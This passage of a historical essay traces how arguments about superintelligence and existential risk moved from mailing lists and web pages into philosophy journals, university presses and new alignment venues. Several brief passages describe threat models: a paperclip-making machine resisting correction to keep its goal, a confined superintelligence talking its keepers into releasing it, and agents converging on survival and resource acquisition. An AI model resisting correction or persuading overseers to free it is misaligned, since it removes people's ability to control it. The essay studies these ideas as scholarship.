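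A decade later Bostrom offered an "improved classification scheme", but the original definition lasted. Jehn and colleagues credit the 2002 paper with introducing the term "existential risk". They also found that as research spread to other disciplines, most of it still linked back to the founding texts, probably to cite their definitions. The early response was thin. Bostrom (2009) counted only "three serious books and one major paper" on existential risk from recent years, and the paper was presumably his own.

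### Paperclips in a conference volume

In 2003 Bostrom published a short paper on superintelligence, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in the proceedings of InterSymp, a conference on systems research and cybernetics. The paper introduced an example that later became famous, in which a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

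One argument in the paper is as tidy as those in the philosophy journals. Suppose a machine's top goal is X, and it is considering whether to change that goal to Y. It judges the change by its current goal. With goal Y, it would be less likely to bring about X, so it will keep X. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly, provided it has a single, clearly identified top goal. By the same reasoning, the paperclip maker would resist correction. There are exceptions, for instance if other agents can read the machine's goals and will help it only if it changes them, but a referee could have raised these and Bostrom could have answered them.

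Bostrom's advice on timing is less secure. He favoured developing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible. He reasoned that if nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive both technologies, but if superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can deal with nanotechnology. If, for example, nanotechnology carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and superintelligence 20 per cent, facing both gives a combined risk of 28 per cent, so developing superintelligence first looks better. But if the extra years let researchers cut the risk from superintelligence below about 11 per cent, waiting is safer. Bostrom did not discuss how much safer delay might make superintelligence.

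He called the paper a "cartoonish sketch of a few selected ideas". None of its ten references is to an established philosophy or AI journal. He cited "preliminary experimental evidence" from Yudkowsky's website for the claim that a confined superintelligence might talk its keepers into releasing it. Yudkowsky had played the machine in typed conversations and persuaded volunteers to let him out, but kept the conversations secret, so nobody could examine how he did it.

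The *Review of Contemporary Philosophy* reprinted the paper in 2006. Bostrom's Oxford institute also lists it in an anthology called *Science Fiction and Philosophy*.

### The symposium in *Futures*

One established journal, *Futures*, did publish a paper directly about superintelligence. The journal is for people who study the future, so it routinely published forecasts. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) argued that there were no grounds for dismissing the possibility of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years, a more cautious claim than his 1998 case for superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. Much of the supporting material was the same, and he thanked the same five readers. The paper's only figure came from Moravec's article in the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

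He estimated that the fastest supercomputers would reach even the high estimate of the brain's power before 2019. He said the software could come from learning how the brain works or from scanning a particular brain and simulating it. He concluded that artificial minds would be cheap to copy, would soon surpass people, would speed up technology in general, and would be independent agents rather than mere tools. If their speed doubled every two years, machines that started level with people would think more than a hundred times faster than people after fourteen years. He allowed that improvement might get harder as the easy gains ran out, and said there was no clear way to predict this. He did not discuss human extinction.

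Five commentaries accompanied the article in 2003. Bostrom, in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, responds to all five.

Ellen Jenkins agreed that the prospect deserved attention but thought Bostrom had confused progress on AI's modest goals with progress towards its grand ones. She was astonished that he considered cameras and robotic limbs an adequate substitute for human experience, with its culture and emotion. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor impairments from early life can still develop normal minds, so limited senses and movement are no great obstacle. His reply addresses the amount of sensory input better than it addresses culture. Jenkins also proposed that people differ from thinking machines in their ability to "just be", and Bostrom answered that he had several gadgets doing that in a box under his bed. He conceded that the word "outsmart" wrongly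 suggested hostile machines.

Steve Fuller, a sociologist of science, accepted the forecast but doubted its importance. He thought history depends on knowledge that reaches a critical mass of reasonably well-off people, not on what an elite possesses. He wanted reasons to think that the middle classes would have access to superhuman computers. Bostrom answered that software is cheap to copy, and that even a few such machines could invent things that affect everyone.

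Jerry Ravetz, a philosopher of science, said that anyone who follows the failures of large computer systems will soon lose such fantasies. Bostrom thought this might apply to hand-written programs, which tend to fail completely when something goes wrong. Brains work reliably although their parts are unreliable, and machines modelled on them might too. He agreed that software was the hardest part of the problem.

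Graham Molitor broadly accepted the article but noted that faster supercomputers already existed. Bostrom explained that he had written the article in 1999. Rakesh Kapoor objected to the whole enterprise, calling AI "value-less and soul-less" and asking what it would do for the 1.2 billion people living on less than a dollar a day. He also brought up Bostrom's transhumanism. Bostrom replied that a technology can be worth having without ending poverty, war and climate change, and that he was involved in transhumanism because he worried about where technology was heading.

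This was substantive criticism from people outside Bostrom's circle, which was rare on the Extropians list and in the transhumanist journal. Fuller and Kapoor asked who would benefit, a question that hardly came up in Hanson's week on the list. Judging by Bostrom's reply, though, none of the five challenged the estimate of the brain's computing power or the claim that human-level machines would quickly lead to superhuman ones. Bostrom had written in the paper's abstract that these were issues "philosophers ought to start thinking about", but few philosophers read the journal that published it.

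### Citations, delays and the missing submissions

The ranking site AcademicInfluence gives citation counts for these papers in an undated list, *Nick Bostrom*:

| Paper | Outlet | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation argument | *Philosophical Quarterly*, 2003 | 397, plus 244 under a second entry |
| "Existential Risks" | *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2002 | 351 |
| "Astronomical Waste" | *Utilitas*, 2003 | 153 |
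| "Ethical Issues" | Conference volume, 2003 | 95 |
| "When Machines Outsmart Humans" | *Futures*, 2003 | 44 |
| Adam and Eve paper | *Synthese*, 2001 | 31 |
| Reply to Korb and Oliver | *Mind*, 1999 | 29 |

The list contains errors, such as crediting Bostrom with a paper on fracture fluid, so only large differences in citation counts are meaningful. "Existential Risks" has about twelve times as many citations as the article in *Mind*, so publication in a minor outlet clearly did not keep it from being cited. But most research that uses the term dates from after 2010, when Bostrom was running an institute at Oxford, and researchers can cite the paper's definition without testing its argument.

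Philosophy journals were evidently willing to print work about extinction, which is the conclusion of the doomsday argument and one of the three possibilities in the simulation argument. "Astronomical Waste", which *Utilitas* printed a year after "Existential Risks", is directly about existential risk. In it Bostrom argued that utilitarians should care far more about whether humanity survives to colonise space than about how soon, because cutting the risk of disaster by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. The paper is only seven pages long and is about what an established moral theory implies. Even the word that Walker had removed from his journal's title was acceptable to the *Journal of Value Inquiry*, which in 2003 printed Bostrom's "Human Genetic Enhancements: A Transhumanist Perspective".

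The pattern suggests that editors of philosophy journals wanted a question their specialists already recognised and an answer they could test. Alternatively, Bostrom's papers on observation selection may have been better than a survey that began as a talk, because it was the subject of his doctoral research and he had spent years on them.

Bostrom may never have offered "Existential Risks" to a philosophy journal. A curriculum vitae lists only accepted papers, and no one outside the journals knows what else he sent them. He had reasons not to submit it to one. The simulation argument took almost two years from first version to print, and the *Futures* article took about four, although he may have submitted it late. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* was free to read, and its readers already cared about the subject. It also belonged to an association he had co-founded, and the journal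 had not published an article for sixteen months when he gave his talk in April 2001.

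## From the web to university presses and philosophy journals, 2005 to 2014

By 2003, when the symposium in *Futures* appeared, Bostrom had left Yale for a postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He could now publish under a famous university's name, but nobody was funding a research group on superintelligence or human extinction. In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author, funded one.

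### James Martin's gift

Ough reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) that Bostrom learned of Martin's plan to fund research on the future through Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. Members of the institute also tell a story that he won Martin over at a dinner for donors by talking about existential risk and transhumanism. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013. If the story is true, the subject that Walker had found so awkward to name among Canadian philosophers did not put Martin off.

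In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history. A small part of it funded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), enough to employ a few people for three years. Sandberg puts the initial funding and its extensions up to 2012 at £1.3 million, equivalent to less than 2 per cent of the gift.

The EU-funded project on human enhancement ran from 2006 to 2008. Bioethicists were already debating the subject, and FHI shared offices with an Oxford centre for practical ethics. Sandberg says the staff tried to produce the promised "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions they cared about. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters, and had 32 more journal papers in preparation. That is a lot for a director and three researchers. Sandberg concedes that some of it may have served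 mainly to fulfil grants.

The pressure to write "academically legible" papers also affected hiring. Faculty from outside the institute sat on appointment panels, and some recruits had to produce work they could follow. Sandberg quotes a worry, posted on LessWrong, that private donors might hold the less relevant, grant-funded work against the institute. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough quotes Niel Bowerman, a later assistant director, as saying that the philosophy faculty's "currency" was peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, and that FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

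In November 2006 the institute also started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, where Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about the intelligence explosion in 2008. The blog later became Hanson's own, and LessWrong grew out of it.

It is hard to say how much the work on enhancement delayed FHI's work on AI safety. FHI hired its first technical AI safety researcher in 2011, six years after it opened. With unrestricted money it might have started sooner, though Sandberg also says the staff only gradually came to see AI as more important than enhancement. Without the enhancement work there would probably have been no institute, since the appointment panels and the grants came with the university.

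### *Global Catastrophic Risks*

In 2008, Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Its chapters include two by Yudkowsky and others on asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and advanced nanotechnology. The book was easier to referee than "Existential Risks" because a press could send chapters on different subjects to different specialists.

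The title also helped, because a "global catastrophe" need not threaten the whole species, so researchers who thought extinction far-fetched could contribute without endorsing that possibility. FHI held a conference with the same title that year. AI was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was among the speakers. Sandberg calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community around such risks.

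Yudkowsky's AI chapter gained respectability from its publisher and from appearing alongside work by specialists on asteroids. A reader who trusted the press might reasonably have taken the chapter more seriously than a web page, but those specialists had not checked its claims about self-improving machines, and few people in 2008 could have claimed to be specialists in that subject.

### Chalmers's argument

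The intelligence explosion itself reached a philosophy journal two years later, in 2010, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published a 59-page article by Chalmers. He was already a leading figure in the journal, which was interdisciplinary. He had started thinking about the idea in the early 1990s as a graduate student in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt he had thought of it himself, but later decided that he had probably absorbed it from others, since he had come across Moravec's *Mind Children*. In 1996 he defended the idea on Australian television in a discussion with two well-known AI researchers.

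In the notation of Chalmers, the three premises are that, absent defeaters:

1. AI (human-level machines) will exist within centuries.
2. AI+ (machines more intelligent than any person) will follow within decades.
3. AI++ (superintelligence) will follow within further decades.

Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If machines turn out to be unable to design better machines, for example, the argument fails without any defeater. He admitted that some cases, such as a shortage of resources, are hard to classify.

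He gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it (simulate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour), and the result would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

Chalmers's second premise depends on how people first build AI. He calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Computer programs and learning algorithms usually are extendible. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as he points out, doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the method that best supports his first premise, does not by itself support the second, because copying a brain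 more accurately does not make it more intelligent. Chalmers acknowledges this, but answers that emulated brains would probably help people find an extendible method.

Chalmers supports the third premise by turning Good's reasoning into a proof by induction. Let δ be the amount by which the first AI+ exceeds its creator. If every machine can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, a long enough series will reach AI++. The proof depends crucially on what he calls the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis doesn't have to hold for ever, only until the series reaches AI++. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means 100 times human intelligence, that takes 49 consecutive generations.

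Chalmers also repaired a weakness in Good's version of the argument, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. He says the argument still works for any ability *G*, perhaps programming, if systems with more *G* are better at making systems with more of it. Anything else people care about, *H*, will then grow too if enough extra *G* always produces some extra *H*. This has to be judged separately for each *H*, and he finds it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

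### What the restatement added

Chalmers says in a note that the main themes had "been discussed many times before by others", especially outside universities, and that he wanted to analyse them and bring them to philosophers and scientists. He credits Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Yudkowsky for particular ideas. The people he thanks for comments include Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, both of the Singularity Institute.

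Very little of the basic argument was new, but with its premises stated separately, a critic had to say which one was false instead of dismissing "the singularity" in general. A critic who thought brains were not machines had to dispute the first premise, and one who expected diminishing returns had to dispute the third. Listing the premises also showed how much the argument depended on the proportionality thesis, which Good had used without stating it.

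Chalmers's restatement was much easier to defend than the earlier forecasts, but it was also much less useful to anyone deciding what to do now. Vinge had expected superhuman intelligence by 2030, and Bostrom had made a case for it by 2033. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. He asked readers to accept only that it would come within centuries.

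### Pigliucci, Prinz and Block

Before the article appeared, Chalmers presented it as a talk at the City University of New York. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci was in the audience and published a scathing response. He thought Chalmers was extrapolating from faster computers to more intelligent ones, had defined none of his key terms, and had hedged his conclusion with "absent defeaters", which seemed to mean that the conclusion was true unless something made it false. He also thought such talks gave philosophy a bad name.

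Brown, also a philosopher, replied in *The Singularity, Again* that Pigliucci had misunderstood. Brown had heard the same talk and could not remember whether Chalmers used the word "extrapolation", but said that the argument did not depend on it and started from what evolution had managed blindly. Brown is clearly right about the printed article, which also contains the definitions that Pigliucci missed and the restriction on defeaters, whether or not they were in the talk. Pigliucci was fair to demand positive reasons to believe each step, and the printed arguments for the third premise are the thinnest.

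His reaction is also the kind of evidence that is missing for the 1990s. He was a professional philosopher, and he publicly treated the subject as an embarrassment even when one of the best-known members of his profession raised it. A doctoral student who raised it could have expected a worse reaction.

Brown also describes a seminar at which Jesse Prinz and Ned Block commented on the paper. Prinz thought human extinction more likely than a singularity, and listed an alien attack and a depressed teenager with a tiny nuclear weapon among the possible causes. Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not produce an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's answer satisfied Brown, but if the tricks really are separate, a machine could get steadily better at programming without getting better at much else.

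### Twenty-six commentaries

The 2012 commentaries ranged from Susan Blackmore's four pages to Barry Dainton's 44, according to the contents list of the journal's publisher, Imprint Academic. By Chalmers's rough count, four endorsed the singularity as likely, eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and seven were wholly sceptical. The count is a poor guide to academic opinion because the contributors included Bostrom, Kurzweil, Goertzel and others who had been writing in favour of the idea for years.

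Chalmers had hoped that sceptics would say which premise they rejected. Of the seven wholehearted sceptics, only three engaged with his arguments in detail. One was McDermott, who pointed out that if each gain is much smaller than the one before, the series of machines will approach a limit. Chalmers correctly answered that his definitions rule this out, since each step must be at least δ, but he acknowledged that McDermott could still deny that real machines would keep improving by at least that much.

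Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that ordinary computers can do only what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do, and that no series of them could create a machine of a more powerful class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class as ordinary computers, so a machine in that class could still be much more intelligent than Einstein.

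Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade and culture was developing too, so intelligence would eventually reach any level without an explosion. Chalmers calculated that this rate would add 90 points in 300 years, which might produce AI+ but nothing like the gap in intelligence between a mouse and a person. Hanson's complaint shows how much longer the timescale under discussion had become since the 1990s.

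Shulman and Bostrom found a problem with the argument from evolution. Intelligent beings will always find that evolution produced them, even if it almost never produces intelligence, so the human case is weak evidence of how hard intelligence is to produce. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to their ways of rescuing the argument, but the symposium led him to give it a secondary role and rely mainly on brain emulation.

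Two commentators thought the subject deserved little attention. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war more important, and Dennett worried more about people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answered that a topic can matter without being the most important one. If there were even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment. His reply is convincing against the claim that nobody should bother, but it doesn't show that those hundred people would achieve anything. Chalmers admitted that nobody could judge this before they had tried.

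Chalmers was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought the argument might largely depend on. According to Awret, though, Igor Aleksander argued that greater intelligence might bring diminishing returns in design ability. Chalmers discussed other parts of Aleksander's commentary in his reply, but not this point.

A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered the best test of the thesis, which Chalmers included in his reply. Imagine a "superteacher", better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could produce still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain may also prevent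 an explosion. A defender of the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing machines is different, and Chalmers thought the comparison worth pursuing.

Dennett, the most distinguished commentator on Chalmers's article, respected its rigour but was not persuaded. In the abstract of *The mystery of David Chalmers*, Dennett (2012) praised the article's clarity, fairness and "impressive scholarship", then called it a mystery story. Three years later, in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, Dennett (2015) wrote that the idea of the Singularity had "the earmarks of an urban legend".

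### *Superintelligence* as a publishing event

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing until it became the whole project, and FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011. Before the book came out, some of the material appeared in Bostrom's paper "The Superintelligent Will", published in 2012 in *Minds and Machines*, a journal that publishes philosophy about AI. In it he defends the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and the "instrumental convergence thesis", that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. Bostrom had made the point behind the first thesis to Yudkowsky on the Extropians mailing list in 1998, fourteen years before the paper was published.

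Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. Bill Gates and Elon Musk recommended it. Ough writes that Sam Altman, who then ran a Silicon Valley start-up programme, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

Brundage (2015) reviewed Bostrom's book for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. He wrote that the subject had previously been "mostly confined to" conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books, and that the book was more up-to-date, clear, rigorous and comprehensive than any of them. He thought it had demolished the "null hypothesis" that nobody needs to take the future risks of AI seriously yet. His comparison leaves out Chalmers's article and the symposium, which are neither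 conference papers nor journalism, so it makes the earlier literature look thinner than it was.

Brundage was less impressed by the policy chapters. Bostrom repeated his 2002 advice to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Brundage found this hard to disagree with but of little help in deciding which technologies to slow, or how. He also thought the book had not settled whether an intelligence explosion would happen. For the case against, he relied on a blog post by Hanson, a LessWrong post by Katja Grace and an interview with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hanson argued that innovation is spread across many projects, so one project could hardly get ahead of the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it progress faster. Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit the progress of both machines and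 people.

The first round of criticism appeared on the web, and the journal later recorded it for readers who would never have looked on LessWrong. Hanson published his post in July 2014. Brundage sent his review to the journal in September, and Grace's post followed in October. The editors accepted a revised version of the review in July 2015.

### The growth model and Thorstad's critique

The part of the book most open to checking is its model of how fast a machine might improve. Bostrom calculates the rate by dividing "optimization power", the effort and skill that go into improving the system, by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving it. Thorstad reports that in Bostrom's main example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

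These figures follow from a short equation. Let *I* be the machine's intelligence, with *I* = 1 when it contributes as much to its own improvement as its human developers do, and let *R* be recalcitrance:

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)/*R*

The 1 represents the developers' constant effort. Bostrom sets *R* = 1/*I*, so improvement gets easier as the machine gets more intelligent. He chooses *k* so that the developers alone would double its intelligence every 18 months. The first row below shows his case, and the others change only the assumption about *R*.

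| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion (*R* = 1/*I*) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays the same (*R* = 1) | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion (*R* = *I*) | 15 months | about 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes roughly a year in every case, so someone watching the machine improve over that year would have trouble telling which row applied, although the rows lead to completely different futures.

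Thorstad thinks the evidence points towards rising recalcitrance. His 25-page article, which *Philosophical Studies* published online in 2024, examines the growth assumptions and the published defences of them. Good's chapter never received this kind of attention from a specialist journal. Bostrom had supported his first-row assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computers kept doubling in power under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept the doublings going by spending far more on it.

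He adds several general reasons for doubt. Good ideas get harder to find in most fields because the easy ones are found first. A single bottleneck can slow a whole process. For example, if nine tenths of an algorithm's running time could be eliminated but the rest could not be reduced, the algorithm would run only ten times faster. Physical limits and shortages of energy or capital would also slow growth. He also says that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

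Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers concentrates on the defence of the proportionality thesis. Chalmers had pointed out that the small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, with Turing designing a computer and the average person nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and is not evidence about the fortieth generation of machines. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small, or that it was the same as intelligence.

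This is the criticism Chalmers had hoped for in 2012, and it succeeds on the Turing example. Other parts are weaker. The chess rating scale, for example, is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points against that opponent, and one rated 800 above about a hundred times as many, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Chalmers had warned that an argument about growth can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, and his warning applies to sceptics' arguments too. Falling research productivity also doesn't settle how fast AI will improve, since the chip industry made up for it with more researchers, and machines that do research could be copied.

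Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", but his evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. He concludes more carefully that the hypothesis's defenders have not met their burden of proof. He acknowledges that some arguments for existential risk from AI do not need an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they must then explain how less powerful machines, arriving more slowly, could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it.

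### Arguments, names and progress in AI

Better arguments, the reputations of people and institutions, or progress in AI could have brought the subject into universities. Progress in AI cannot explain how FHI began or why a journal devoted two issues to the intelligence explosion. Martin made his gift in 2005 and Chalmers published his article in 2010, both before the 2012 image-recognition result that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks. Chalmers wrote in the article that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

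Reputation explains more of this early period, but it was not enough to win attention for Good's chapter, nor was a precise argument enough for Solomonoff's equations. Chalmers had a famous name, a clear argument and an editor willing to ask dozens of people for replies. His name probably mattered more than the argument, because the argument was largely Good's and had been available for 45 years.

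By 2014 the three causes are hard to separate. *Superintelligence* had an Oxford author and an Oxford publisher, was more thorough than anything before it, and appeared just as neural networks were improving fast. James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, which Brundage lists among the journalistic books, had covered much of the same ground for a commercial publisher in 2013. It appeared during the same period of progress in AI but seems to have made much less impression on academics. The state of AI was therefore probably not enough by itself, but the two books differ in both authority and argument, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of those two.

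Sandberg says that FHI's funding rose substantially after the book's success. In 2018 Open Philanthropy alone granted the institute £13.3 million, ten times what Martin's school had provided in its first round of support. The university-press bestseller does not fully explain the grant, since Karnofsky of GiveWell, Open Philanthropy's parent, was already arguing about AI risk on LessWrong two years before the book came out.

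Progress in AI probably matters most for what happened afterwards. Sandberg regards the advances of the 2010s and 2020s as partly vindicating FHI's early interest, and they gave people with no interest in philosophy a reason to care about the question. Thorstad's article on the singularity hypothesis fits this pattern. Although he considers the case for it poor, his reasons for examining it include its influence on how the public thinks about AI and on where philanthropists send their money.

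## What publishing outside the journals did to the field's style and credibility

By 2024, when Thorstad's article appeared, writers had discussed the case for an intelligence explosion in nearly every kind of outlet, from a mailing list to a specialist philosophy journal. The table compares the main ones.

| Outlet | Who checked the work | Time to publication | Main readers | Usual form | Later standing |
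|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians list | Whoever replied | Minutes | Transhumanists | Messages, links to drafts | A source for historians |
| Personal web pages | The author's friends | A day | Anyone who found them | Essays, revised for years | A few well known, many obsolete |
| *Journal of Transhumanism* | Volunteer referees, then open comment | Months | Transhumanists, some academics | Articles | One much-cited paper |
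| *Futures* | Editors, then published commentators | Up to four years | People who study the future | Article with replies | Modest |
| Philosophy journals | Specialist referees | One to two years | Philosophers | Usually a single argument | High |
| University presses | Outside readers | Several years | Academics and the public | Books | High |

Strict review did not guarantee attention, since "Existential Risks" has far more citations than Bostrom's article in *Mind*. But the formal outlets were much better at attracting critics from outside the author's circle. Korb and Oliver, Fuller, Kapoor and McDermott all objected in print, and it is very unlikely that any of them would have joined the Extropians list to do so.

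### Which habits came from the outlet

Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote for both kinds of outlet, so their papers show which habits they dropped when an editor was involved.

The clearest effect on style was length. "Creating Friendly AI" is many times as long as Yudkowsky's chapter on the same subject for Oxford University Press, and "Existential Risks" is about four times as long as "Astronomical Waste". Eminent authors such as Good and Chalmers could also be long-winded in print, but the web let anyone publish at any length.

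The papers' wide range owes more to their subject than to where they were published. Estimating when machines will match human intelligence requires discussing neurons, chips and software. But *Global Catastrophic Risks* covered a wide range by giving each chapter to someone who knew its topic, so having one author cover everything was partly a choice. Bostrom defended that choice in 1997, when he called for polymaths.

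Rough numerical estimates appeared in many kinds of outlets. Solomonoff published his in a management journal, and *Philosophical Quarterly* printed Bostrom's figure for a computer the size of a planet. The simulation argument depended very little on that figure, whereas Bostrom's 1998 forecast depended almost entirely on its estimates, including a fifteen-year guess about software. A philosophy referee would probably have told him to defend that guess or remove it.

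New ideas need names, and philosophers coin them as freely as anyone ("self-indication assumption" is no more elegant than "seed AI"). But Yudkowsky's "domdules" and his new pronoun for machines were unnecessary and reflected his own taste. He used far fewer such terms when he wrote for a university press.

The practice of revising work after publication came entirely from the web, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky could change a page without keeping the old version. The correction to the simulation formula, however, is a separate, dated article, so readers can still compare it with the original.

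The habit of citing within a small circle is harder to blame on publishing outside the journals, because academics had mostly left the subject alone and in 1998 there were few other people to cite. Still, Bostrom's 1997 essay missed Good, Solomonoff and Vinge, and "Creating Friendly AI" cited only one article from an AI journal. The shortage of sources doesn't excuse these omissions, which referees are there partly to catch.

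### Where safety research appears now

Most of the 1990s outlets have a modern equivalent. LessWrong does much of what the Extropians list did. Since 29 October 2018 it has had a more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, for technical work on making an AI system's goals match what people want. The wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum* traces it to a smaller forum set up around 2015. The founders wrote that they might have started a conference or a journal two decades earlier, but an online forum now seemed more promising because it allowed faster and more comprehensive peer review.

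Their forum does have a kind of gatekeeping, though it mostly vets members instead of reviewing individual papers as a journal does. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member, and applicants must earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

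Safety researchers also post preprints on arXiv, as machine learning researchers of all kinds now do. Bostrom's way of publishing in 1997 would look quite ordinary in a computer science department today. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 paper as a preprint in January 2025, and other researchers had built on it for months before *Nature* published a reviewed version that September. Adam Gleave, who founded the research non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

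AI companies publish much of their own safety research, and they have added a form of internal review that hardly existed in the 1990s. A web page in 1998 went through neither peer review nor a communications department. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who scrutinized papers and blog posts. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, and staff avoided projects they did not expect the company to approve. A former researcher there said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections from one company, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

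The newest outlet, the Alignment Journal, is peer-reviewed. Announcing it in *An Alignment Journal coming soon*, its managing editors, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026), argued that forums and preprint servers avoid the slowness of journals "at the expense of quality certification and institutional legitimacy". The journal plans to pay referees roughly $500 to $2,000 a paper. One proposed scale would pay a referee $600 for submitting a standard review of a twenty-page paper a week early. Each accepted paper will carry a "reviewer abstract", in which a referee describes its contribution and weaknesses. Researchers can nominate themselves to review a submission, much as Hanson invited readers of a mailing list to do in 1998, though the field is now far larger.

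The Alignment Journal's senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, as well as a former associate of Yudkowsky's institute. Philanthropic funds are paying for its first year. The editors planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. The journal requires authors to post a preprint on the web before they submit.

Specialists in the subject now have a journal of their own. Its editors want claims that do not depend on any particular AI model, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Bostrom's 2003 argument that a machine will try to preserve its top goal fits that description. The editors would probably reject "Existential Risks", since they decline surveys "without deep synthesis" and are unlikely for now to review work on governance. When a reader of the first announcement asked about very speculative philosophy,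 one of the organisers answered that even a "slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal. Editors of the older journals had some of the same worries.

The vocabulary has lasted too. Another reader thought the announcement addressed LessWrong more than the wider research world, and listed phrases such as "status-chasing bottleneck" and "counterfactually positive impact". An organiser replied that this was "just how we tend to talk" and promised to write more conventionally.

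### Ahmed's study of the field's culture

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton gave the fullest outside description of these habits in a 2024 study of AI safety's "epistemic culture", meaning the way a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a paper on research standards, describes their method as ethnography, in which researchers study a community by observing what its members do.

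They argued that several overlapping communities had merged into one. Its members drew on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time), on longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority) and on the study of existential risk. In an abstract published by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, the team names four activities that hold the community together:

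- **Community-building online**, through web forums and career advice.
- **Forecasting**, in which people estimate when AI will reach some level of ability or cause some harm.
- **Safety research** itself.
- **Prize competitions** for work on questions the community cares about.

Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they carry the ideas into wider debate. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that people posted unreviewed research on forums and built on one another's work very quickly because they thought the matter so urgent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports that her team found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of intellectual monoculture. It proposes rules to counter this, including compulsory sharing of research materials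 so that outsiders can check claims.

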